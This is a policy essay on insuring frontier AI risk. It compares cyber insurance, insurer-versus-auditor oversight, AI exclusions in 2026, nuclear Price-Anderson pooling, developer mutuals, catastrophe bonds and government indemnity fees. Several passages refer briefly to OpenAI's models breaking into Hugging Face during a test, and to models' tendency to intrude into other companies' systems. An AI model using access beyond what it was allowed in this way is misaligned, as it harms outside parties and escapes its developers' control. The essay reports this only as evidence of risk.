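Weil thinks an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford this. He says that if a company can't pay its premium, the system is working, because it steers the company away from activities that don't benefit society. But that is true only if the premium reflects the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims, so the developer without the safeguard might pay between $167 million and $250 million for full cover, not $100 million. A premium that high could stop an activity whose benefits exceed its expected harm.

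The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld also objects that the usual argument for strict liability overlooks how much such liability would add to the cost of compensating people through insurance, according to The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*.

The effect of compulsory insurance depends heavily on its design. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares two versions. The first would make many developers and deployers buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, and would allow captives and exclusions. According to the paper, insurers would probably compete for this business and wait to learn about the risk from claims, with little benefit to safety. The second would make only a few frontier developers buy cover, of about $2 billion or more, for specific catastrophic risks, and would ban captives and the usual exclusions.

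Even the second version might have a limited effect. In the running example, $2 billion of cover would cost $20 million a year without the safeguard and $10 million with it, so the saving would pay for only half of the safeguard. The developer would also have its own assets to protect, because the accident would do $8 billion of damage beyond the policy's limit. The compulsory policy would lower the amount a developer must have to lose before the safeguard is worth buying, from $4 billion to $2 billion. The law would change the decision of developers worth between those amounts, assuming they judge the risk correctly. Smaller developers would still skip the safeguard, and larger ones would have bought it anyway.

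AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests licensing frontier developers only if they issue catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money in advance to cover a disaster. It is unclear whether anyone would sell enough cover for such risks.

### The warning from cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff predict, based on the history of cyber insurance, that AI insurance premiums won't reward safety.

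In 2002, California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. Victims who learned of the breaches sued, and insurers began to sell cover for the legal costs. Many people hoped that this insurance would also make computers more secure. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* described how lower premiums would reward companies for better protection. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to help the market grow. The department hoped that companies would improve their security to get cheaper insurance, just as building owners install sprinklers to get cheaper fire cover.

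The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) say in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it did little to make computers more secure. One reason was a lack of data. Companies did not have to report most incidents other than breaches of personal data, and many kept them secret. The data also went out of date quickly, because attackers changed their methods as defences improved. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in claims for ransomware attacks, which lock a company's files until it pays, surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

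Insurers also struggled to assess individual companies. Most relied on long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication even if it has forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A proper inspection takes money and expert staff, and brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep assessments light. An insurer that insisted on a thorough assessment risked losing the customer to a less demanding rival.

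Insurers don't seem to have checked the answers often, either. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) found only one case in which an insurer had refused to pay because the customer hadn't followed the security practices in its contract. The paper infers that most insurers never audited their customers, although some disputes may have ended in private settlements.

Insurers found companies so hard to assess that most based premiums on revenue and industry. Their lawyers made incidents harder to learn from by sometimes discouraging investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff used the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be at least as bad for AI. A company hacked with AI-written software, for example, may never find out that AI was involved.

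Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for harms that are visible and frequent, such as crashes by self-driving cars, which insurers could probably model well. For most other AI risks, they favour laws that require companies to report incidents and to test and audit their systems. They admit that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers, but regulators can at least make companies hand over information. The federal government did not pass a broad law on reporting cyber incidents until 2022, 20 years after California's law on data breaches.

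More recent evidence suggests that AI insurers do face an information problem. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in September 2026, says insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the customers' claimed safeguards exist. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, but the gap suggests some underwriters are too optimistic.

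Other writers are more optimistic about the lessons of cyber insurance. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI cover to develop as cyber cover did, which they call "a thriving, $16.6 billion business" in the United States. The size of that business is evidence that insurers can learn to sell cover for a new technology, but not that the cover makes customers safer. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, comes closer to answering Schwarcz and Wolff by arguing that nervous insurers helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Mukherjee and Chang also think that cyber policies came to require and reward particular safeguards, though they acknowledge that insurers have struggled to identify the most effective ones.

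### Trout's reply

Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, agrees with much of what Schwarcz and Wolff say about the past but thinks they underestimate what insurers can do with better tools and laws.

Trout says cyber insurers have recently begun to solve their information problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on annual questionnaires, and they broadly agree on some safeguards every customer should have. An insurer can insist on those safeguards even if it can't calculate the right discount for them.

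A 2025 IBM survey that Schwarcz and Wolff cite gives this argument some support. It found that 13% of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those companies had no access controls for their AI systems. An insurer doesn't need a sophisticated model of AI risk to require access controls. The survey would be stronger evidence if it also showed how many of the other companies had such controls.

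But scanning will probably be less useful for frontier developers. An insurer may be able to detect an unprotected server from outside, but not a model's tendency to break into other companies' systems during a test. To find that out, the insurer would need access to the developer's internal tests and the staff who run them. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic have this kind of access, and an insurer could make similar access a condition of cover.

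*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) explores another way to price individual risk, which uses an agent's observed behaviour and the setting where it works to estimate the losses an insurer might have to cover. This may work better for a deployer whose agents repeat the same task thousands of times than for a developer whose next model may behave unlike its earlier ones.

Trout also argues that crude pricing is better than none. Cyber insurers have stayed profitable by using rough measures such as a company's size and industry. In 2017, the year of the large WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, they paid out only 32.4% of premiums in claims, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* The paper attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic. But the pandemic can't be the whole explanation if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that ransomware claims surged in 2019.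 The paper also concedes that overall profits are weak evidence of whether insurers price individual customers correctly.

Even a crude premium makes large-scale use of AI more expensive, so Trout expects it to discourage developers from releasing models too quickly or too widely. Suppose an insurer charges the developer in the running example $100 million whether or not it has the safeguard. A model that earns $60 million a year stays off the market, which is probably the right result. A model that earns $150 million goes on sale without the safeguard. A model that earns $90 million also stays off the market, although with the safeguard it would have earned $20 million more than the combined cost of the safeguard and the expected harm. Crude pricing can therefore limit risky activity without making it safer, and it can block careful developers as well as careless ones.

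Trout also worries that lawyers limit what investigators record, and he thinks only policy can fix this. He recommends laws requiring companies to disclose incidents, and liability for catastrophes regardless of fault. If a developer has to pay even when it was careful, it gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness, so its insurer has more reason to spend money on preventing accidents.

On balance, Schwarcz and Wolff have better evidence about prices, since Trout offers no example of a cyber insurer that prices individual customers accurately. He makes a stronger case that insurers can enforce basic precautions. Enforcing them would help more with careless deployers than with frontier developers, whose most important safeguards may not exist yet.

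### Which of Trout's conditions frontier AI meets

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that insurance reduces harm only under certain conditions. Frontier AI clearly meets some of them but not others.

| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies would otherwise take too little care | Largely met for harm to strangers, because developers don't bear most of it and are racing one another |
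| There are few customers, each large enough to justify close attention | Met, because only a few companies train frontier models |
| Liability is clear, strict and stable | Not met in the United States, where Congress and the courts are still debating the rules |
| The insurer has a large sum at stake | Mostly not met, because insurers are reluctant to sell frontier developers enough cover |
| The insurer specialises in the risk and is independent of the customer | Partly met, because specialist start-ups exist but the largest developers can use captives |
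| Harm comes from accidents more than deliberate misuse | Partly met, because criminals can use AI models too |

Congress could change the third condition by passing a strict liability law and improve the next two with a well-designed insurance requirement. The last is harder to change because criminals adapt to safeguards, as they did in cyber insurance.

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, in this case the AI developers. Suppose five developers share all accident costs equally, and one lacks the safeguard. If it bought the safeguard for $20 million, the other four would save $40 million a year between them. They would therefore have good reason to inspect their rival, and they would understand its technology better than an ordinary insurer could.

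Trout says mutuals have the best record of combining financial protection with effective oversight, and that federal law already shields insurers from many antitrust claims. But AI developers already face an antitrust suit over their alleged plan to slow down together, and the administration suspects the largest developers of trying to keep competitors out. Those developers could use a mutual to exclude competitors by setting conditions that favor themselves. Trout notes that a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude AI companies, but someone would have to enforce that rule.

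If developers don't form a mutual, Trout wants the government to require them to insure against catastrophes and to push insurers to offer this cover through a joint company. He expects this to cost developers more than a mutual would, so the threat of it might persuade them to form one.

### Whether insurers are better judges than paid auditors

Weil warns that auditors may be lenient because developers choose and pay them, so he argues that insurers should judge safety instead. An insurer that wrongly passes a dangerous developer has to pay for the resulting accident, whereas an auditor would still keep its fee.

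Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment, which was then new and could burn down the buildings they insured. He also notes that an insurer has a reason to keep watching the developer after the first inspection, because its money remains at risk throughout the policy.

This incentive is stronger when the insurer could lose more. Suppose an inspection costs $5 million a year and would reveal whether the developer in the running example has the safeguard. If the policy pays at most $500 million, the safeguard reduces the insurer's expected claims by only $2.5 million a year, so the inspection isn't worth its price. If the policy pays up to $2 billion, the reduction is $10 million a year, and the insurer has good reason to inspect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*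 cites insurance professionals who said that policies above roughly $100 million already get much more attention than smaller ones.

Insurers also depend on developers for business. Weil argues that competition makes insurers price risk accurately, because one that charges too little loses money on claims and one that charges too much loses customers. But an insurer that charges too much loses customers much sooner than one that charges too little has to pay claims. Even without the safeguard, the developer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident. During that time, an insurer that never inspected anyone could offer the lowest price, win the most customers and look like the best judge of risk. Brokers and customers kept cyber insurers' inspections light, and they could do the same with AI insurers.

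Insurers also don't care about harm unless courts will make their customers pay for it. The Hugging Face break-in did little economic damage, so an insurer might have treated it as a minor claim, even though it suggested that a far worse accident was possible. An auditor that publishes its findings could warn the public about that danger, whereas an insurer might prefer to keep the evidence out of court.

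Weil accepts that having to pay for losses doesn't by itself make insurers good judges of risk. For extreme catastrophes, he says, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, because it would go bankrupt before paying the full cost. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect.

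An insurer has a better incentive than an auditor to assess risk accurately when the possible loss is large enough to justify an inspection but small enough for the insurer to pay. Weil suggests that an insurer could also hire the auditor. The auditor would bring the technical knowledge that most insurers lack, and would answer to a company that loses money if the assessment is wrong.

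## What insurers will cover, and who would pay for a catastrophe

Insurance can make developers safer only if insurers are willing to sell it. In 2026 many large American insurers gained permission to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies. A few specialist insurers sold AI cover, but with limits far below the cost of a major accident.

### Which insurers are excluding AI

American businesses commonly carry a general liability policy, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Many insurers base these policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. ISO's optional exclusions for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026. Their definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that can create text, images, code or other content, so it includes both a chatbot that drafts emails and an agent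 that moves money.

More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, most using ISO's wording, according to CSIS. The groups include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests.

Insurers allowed to exclude AI don't have to, and AIG says it has no current plans to. But some exclusions are already in force. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of AI exclusions in August, and no replacement cover from "admitted" (state-licensed) insurers. The number of records doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a company's services.

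W.R. Berkley, a large insurer, proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a customer slips on a wet floor and sues the shop, and the complaint mentions that the shop used AI to schedule its cleaners. Under this wording, Berkley could argue that the policy does not cover the claim, even if the schedule had nothing to do with the fall. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions because companies now use AI for ordinary work such as drafting advertisements and screening job applicants.

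Other insurers still cover AI losses but pay only a small part of the policy's usual limit. More exclusions are probably coming. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described growing interest in them, and Verisk confirmed that ISO was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Verisk confirmed this 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the break-in can't have been the reason for drafting them.

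John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers are paid to arrange cover, so they lose business when insurers withdraw it.

### The reasons insurers give

Insurers mostly say that claims are rising and that they can't estimate how far. AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" in its filing and said claims would probably increase over time. The start-up Testudo, which sells insurance against lawsuits over generative AI, counted a 978% rise in such suits in America between 2021 and 2025, from a very low base. Wolfe Research, which doesn't appear to have the same commercial interest, estimated that consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits against American businesses in 2025,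 up 140% in a year.

Insurers also lack information about their own customers. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and found that most answers were based on opinion, because insurers rarely ask how customers use AI.

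In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. AI failed three, had significant trouble with five and passed one. According to CSIS, two of the failures were the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information. CSIS describes the third inconsistently, as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. An insurer needs to know both to set a premium.

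To show how much losses vary, CSIS compares the C$812 that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's mistake with a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. CSIS attributes all three to AI producing false content, but the risks are quite different, since criminals deliberately deceived Arup and Anthropic was settling a copyright claim. An insurer could price these risks separately, as it does fire and theft. The comparison is therefore better evidence against covering all AI risks with one policy than against insuring AI at all.

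### What ordinary policies may still cover

Insurance policies that don't mention AI may still cover harm it causes, which insurers call **silent cover**. If an AI-controlled machine injures a visitor, a general liability policy without an AI exclusion may pay as it would for any other machine. Employment policies may cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool, and cyber policies may cover a data breach that involves AI.

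*Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" as of March 2026, meaning that policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the report, sells explicit AI cover, so it benefits if businesses distrust their existing policies. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) also reports that most insurers' policies are silent on AI, and that this could lead to disputes over which policy, if any, should pay.

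Those disputes may depend on definitions written before AI agents existed. If a cyber policy defines a "user" as an employee or contractor, it may not cover damage caused by a company's own AI agent. A business might learn this only after an accident. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. The case, which didn't involve generative AI, shows how much cover a company can lose when a court interprets a policy.

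A widely cited table makes the gap in coverage look larger than it is. The Geneva Association, adapting work by the insurance broker Aon, compared 14 AI risks with eight types of policy and marked 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded". But a business needs only one suitable policy for each risk. For example, cyber insurance can cover a privacy breach even if the other seven types don't.

### How many businesses want AI cover

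The same Geneva Association report draws on a survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% said they needed cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it.

These answers are weaker evidence of demand than they look. The respondents' job is to buy insurance, an insurers' think tank ran the survey, and saying yes did not commit them to paying. A 10% increase may also buy little cover. A company that pays $200,000 a year would pay $20,000 more. If it has a 1% chance each year of a serious AI loss, that $20,000 would fund at most $2 million of cover, before the insurer's expenses.

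Actual purchases appear to be much lower than stated demand. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). The demand could still be real, since some companies may believe their existing policies cover AI and others may not have found a suitable product.

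Deployers have good reason to want insurance, because developers' contracts leave deployers with many of the losses. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under that limit, a company that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. The copyright indemnities that developers offer are an exception.

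### What the specialists sell

Specialist policies differ in what triggers a payout. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays if the AI system does worse. A lender could receive money when its mortgage-screening tool makes too many mistakes, even if nobody sues. Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026 for medium and large businesses, instead covers lawsuits over generative AI.

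Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, covers poor performance, invented or inaccurate answers and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million. Its customers must be certified against AIUC-1, its standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and have outside evaluators test their systems every quarter. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a policyholder in February 2026.

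Established insurers tend to ask for less or cover less. Beazley asks structured questions about how a customer manages AI. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber insurance in October 2024, including cover for data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data used to train a model. But the added cover applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own models, so it doesn't cover a business that uses ChatGPT. An insurer can inspect a customer's own model more easily than one that belongs to another company.

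Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to combine insurance with direct control of companies' AI agents. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block dangerous actions and cover the remaining risk. This could prevent accidents that a quarterly test would miss, but customers would depend on Harbor's software to recognise dangerous actions in time.

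None of these policies would cover much of the $10 billion accident in the running example. AIUC's $50 million limit is 0.5% of it, and the cover of up to $300 million that OpenAI has reportedly bought through Aon is 3%. Even if an insurer covering $300 million priced the risk perfectly, the $20 million safeguard would reduce its expected claims, and therefore the premium, by only $1.5 million a year. At present limits, insurance gives a frontier developer little reason to prevent a very large accident.

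*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored setting up captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure), as Google and Microsoft have done. A captive brings in no outside money to pay claims unless it buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

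### CSIS's case for government help

CSIS calls insurance the most important regulator of AI use in the United States, because many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as if it were illegal. The evidence is mixed so far. Business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, but most companies probably still had silent cover. If they keep expanding their use of AI after insurers add exclusions, CSIS's claim will look exaggerated.

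Its cheapest proposal is a national database of AI incidents, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously and receive some legal protection, as American pilots do when they report near misses. A new law would require severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure to be reported. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurance can regulate AI, also want compulsory reporting. The database would help insurers price common failures long before they could learn much from it about catastrophes.

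CSIS also wants state insurance commissioners to form a working group with federal officials. The group would recommend how broad exclusions should be, identify the gaps in cover they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's required similar declarations for cyber risks from 2020. CSIS accepts that some insurers would respond by excluding AI, but expects businesses that know they lack cover to seek it.

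Another proposal is to license independent organisations to verify AI systems, so that insurers don't have to rely on customers' descriptions. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the CSIS paper, so support from people without such a connection deserves more weight.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, a promise to help pay for catastrophes that private insurers can't cover. Abraham and Sharkey think fears about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", since ordinary policies already pay some AI claims and specialist cover is growing. CSIS replies that if they are right, the government will never have to pay, so the backstop will cost nothing. But developers that expect the government to cover their worst accidents have less reason to prevent them, even if the government never ends up paying.

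### Why catastrophes are especially hard to insure

Insurers normally use past claims to estimate future ones. No AI accident has caused tens of billions of dollars of damage, so they have no past claims for a catastrophe of that size. A model's abilities can also change a lot within a year, which makes even recent claims a poor guide.

Insurers also rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose 10,000 companies each buy $1 million of cover, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will almost never receive more than 150, so $150 million in premiums would nearly always cover them.

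Now suppose that all 10,000 companies use the same model, and that a single fault, with a 1% chance of appearing each year, would harm them all. The average cost is still $100 million a year. But if the fault appears, the insurer owes $10 billion, and its $150 million in premiums covers only 1.5% of that. This is a real concern because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the models that businesses use through AI companies' programming interfaces. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

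*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model. A deployer with a specialist AI policy might therefore not be covered for a fault it couldn't have prevented. The report acknowledges that these exclusions could cause new disputes, because without good records it may be impossible to tell whether the model failed or the deployer set it up badly.

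Insurers' capital also limits what they will cover, but for a $10 billion loss the main limit is that they can't estimate the risk, so they won't commit that much to one developer. The report estimates that private insurers could absorb a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions, with some strain. For much larger disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, the report predicts that governments would provide most of the money.

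A catastrophe could also make insurers stop covering risks they had previously insured. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers quickly excluded terrorism from many policies. Banks required terrorism cover before they would lend, so major building projects stopped. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares extreme losses with insurers.

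### How nuclear insurance works

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for most proposals to insure AI catastrophes. Electric utilities would not build reactors in the 1950s without a limit on what they could owe, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act combines private insurance, payments shared among reactor owners and a cap on their liability.

Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. A pool of insurers called American Nuclear Insurers provides it, at an average premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million.

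The industry's liability for one accident therefore stops at about $16.3 billion. The table shows who would pay after two hypothetical accidents.

| Who pays | Maximum | $10 billion accident | $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Owners of all 95 reactors | $15.8 billion | $9.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed amount | Nothing | Up to $33.7 billion |

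Victims might wait years for the money. Reactor owners would owe $100 million per reactor after the $10 billion accident, but the law limits their payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so paying in full would take just over four years. After the $50 billion accident, victims might never receive the last $33.7 billion. CSIS describes the federal government as a backstop for the industry's money, but the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that payments above the cap would need approval from Congress, and that the act doesn't specify a source for the money.

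Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares reactor owners the cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims get a guaranteed fund and, after a severe release of radiation, don't have to overcome most of the usual legal defences.

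The system has worked well for small accidents, but no large one has tested it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has required reactor owners to share a loss.

Ordinary American insurance policies all exclude nuclear accidents, and many may soon exclude AI. Congress created a replacement for the missing nuclear cover, but a business or bystander harmed by AI has no equivalent fund to claim from.

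### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Reactors have a single federal regulator, and each accident begins at a known site. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies, which makes it harder to decide when an accident has happened and which losses it caused. Tran also expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". The comparison with reactors works better for accidents during a developer's own tests, such as the Hugging Face break-in, because investigators can trace the damage to one company.

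AI also has far fewer companies to share the cost. If five frontier developers each paid the $158 million that nuclear operators owe per reactor, they would raise $790 million. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would have to pay $3 billion. The largest developers could afford that, but smaller ones might not be able to.

CSIS still prefers the nuclear model to a simple government guarantee, because the industry loses money before taxpayers do. It cites a sketch from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* in which private insurers would cover about $500 million, AI developers would then share losses in the low tens of billions, and the government would pay only above that. Under this plan, private money would cover all of the running example's accident, provided that developers could make their payments.

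### Sharing losses among AI developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani, who all work for AIUC, argue for Trout's idea of a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers. The mutual would enforce safety standards, review members' accidents and pay for shared safety research.

The nuclear industry has a successful mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, but it insures reactor owners' own property, including at least $1.06 billion per site for cleaning up after an accident. A pool of ordinary insurers covers harm to the public. The mutual's record is therefore better evidence about whether competitors can oversee one another than about whether they could compensate millions of people outside the industry.

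The main financial objection to an AI mutual is that its members would all be in the same business. A serious accident at one developer could reduce investment in the others, just when they had to help pay for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says the mutual would need ordinary insurers as partners, but doesn't expect them to provide most of the money. A separate problem is that large developers might use a mutual to exclude smaller rivals.

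Under a related proposal, developers would share only the losses that the responsible company couldn't pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) models this on the funds that pay claims when an American insurer goes bankrupt. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, calculated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

Suppose the developer in the running example is worth $2 billion and causes the $10 billion accident. It would lose everything, and the other developers would owe the remaining $8 billion. Its own incentive to install the safeguard doesn't change, because the safeguard still saves its owners only $10 million a year. But the safeguard now saves the other developers a total of $40 million a year, twice what it costs. They could press the developer to install it, or pay for it themselves.

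The usual objection to making AI developers cover each other's losses is moral hazard, since a developer might take less care if its rivals will pay. Friedman answers that the responsible company should have to use up its own money first. He also points out that the public already bears the losses a bankrupt company can't pay, and that other developers are better placed than the public to prevent them. This is a good answer if developers can see what their rivals are doing, but otherwise careful companies will pay for accidents they couldn't prevent.

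Another weakness of Friedman's formula is that computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a developer is, so installing the safeguard might not reduce the developer's share. Friedman also considers making rivals pay before the responsible company goes bankrupt, in case that company is doing valuable safety research. This would weaken the company's incentive to be careful, though he suggests treating the payments as loans.

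### Selling the risk to investors

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money before anything goes wrong. A separate company holds the money in safe assets, and the AI developer pays the investors a high annual return. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose some or all of it. Because the money is already set aside, payment doesn't depend on an insurer or a rival developer being able to find it after the disaster.

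AI Frontiers estimates that investors in a bond covering AI accidents would want a return of 10% to 14% a year. This is based on a guess that they would lose an average of 2% of their money a year, plus four to six times that amount to compensate them for the uncertainty. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, they could support a bond of about $350 million to $500 million, which would cover at most 5% of a $10 billion accident. Covering all of it at the same rates would cost $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year.

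The bond also needs a precise rule for when investors lose their money. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as a model gaining access to computers without permission, would be quicker, but the bond might pay after a harmless incident or fail to pay after a real disaster. Basing payment on total losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.

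The most serious objection to catastrophe bonds is that investors know much less than developers about the danger. AI Frontiers suggests an independent safety index that would set each developer's payments, but someone would still have to inspect the developers to produce it. An AI disaster would probably make technology shares fall, so investors could lose money on their bonds and shares at once. AI Frontiers suggests they could protect themselves by betting against those shares. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

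AI Frontiers adds that if nobody bought the bonds, this might show the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It might equally show that investors couldn't estimate the risk and didn't want to try.

### A government indemnity with risk-based fees

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters that private insurers can't cover, and require them to pay a fee each time they train a model above a certain size. In the running example, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million a year without the safeguard and $50 million with it. Even a developer worth only $2 billion would buy the safeguard, because it would pay the fee before any accident and couldn't escape it through bankruptcy.

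Trout criticises the fees that the American government once charged for indemnifying nuclear plants. The fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, so owners couldn't reduce them by operating more safely. To avoid this, Trout would set AI fees by surveying experts, including the developers, about the probability of particular disasters.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same.

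Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, because lower estimates mean lower fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, surveying mostly independent experts and fining anyone who colludes. These measures could make the answers more honest, but the experts could still be wrong. If they all thought an accident was a tenth as likely as it was, the fee would fall to $10 million and the safeguard would save the developer only $5 million. It could take decades for anyone to notice the mistake.

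The proposal could also repeat the fault that Trout finds in nuclear fees. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing used for training, adjusted for how efficient the methods are. Unless the survey also judged each developer's precautions, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one that trained a model of the same size.

The government couldn't compensate anyone either after a disaster that killed most of humanity, so for that risk the fee would work as a tax on dangerous training rather than as insurance. Trout proposes spending some of the money on safety research, with more public funding going to projects that several developers were willing to support.

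### Making insurers price imaginary disasters

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act led to a yearly exercise that may be easier to copy than any of these funds. The Treasury Department describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to calculate what they would have to pay. Most have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes.

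These exercises are specific. In the 2026 terrorism scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack shuts down a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings affected, and they estimate property damage, lost business and injury claims. Running the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

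In an AI version, insurers could estimate what they would owe if a widely used model failed at thousands of companies on the same day. To do so, they would have to find out which of their policies silently cover AI. Regulators could then see whether several insurers were likely to fail together, and Congress would have a better idea of how large a backstop might need to be.

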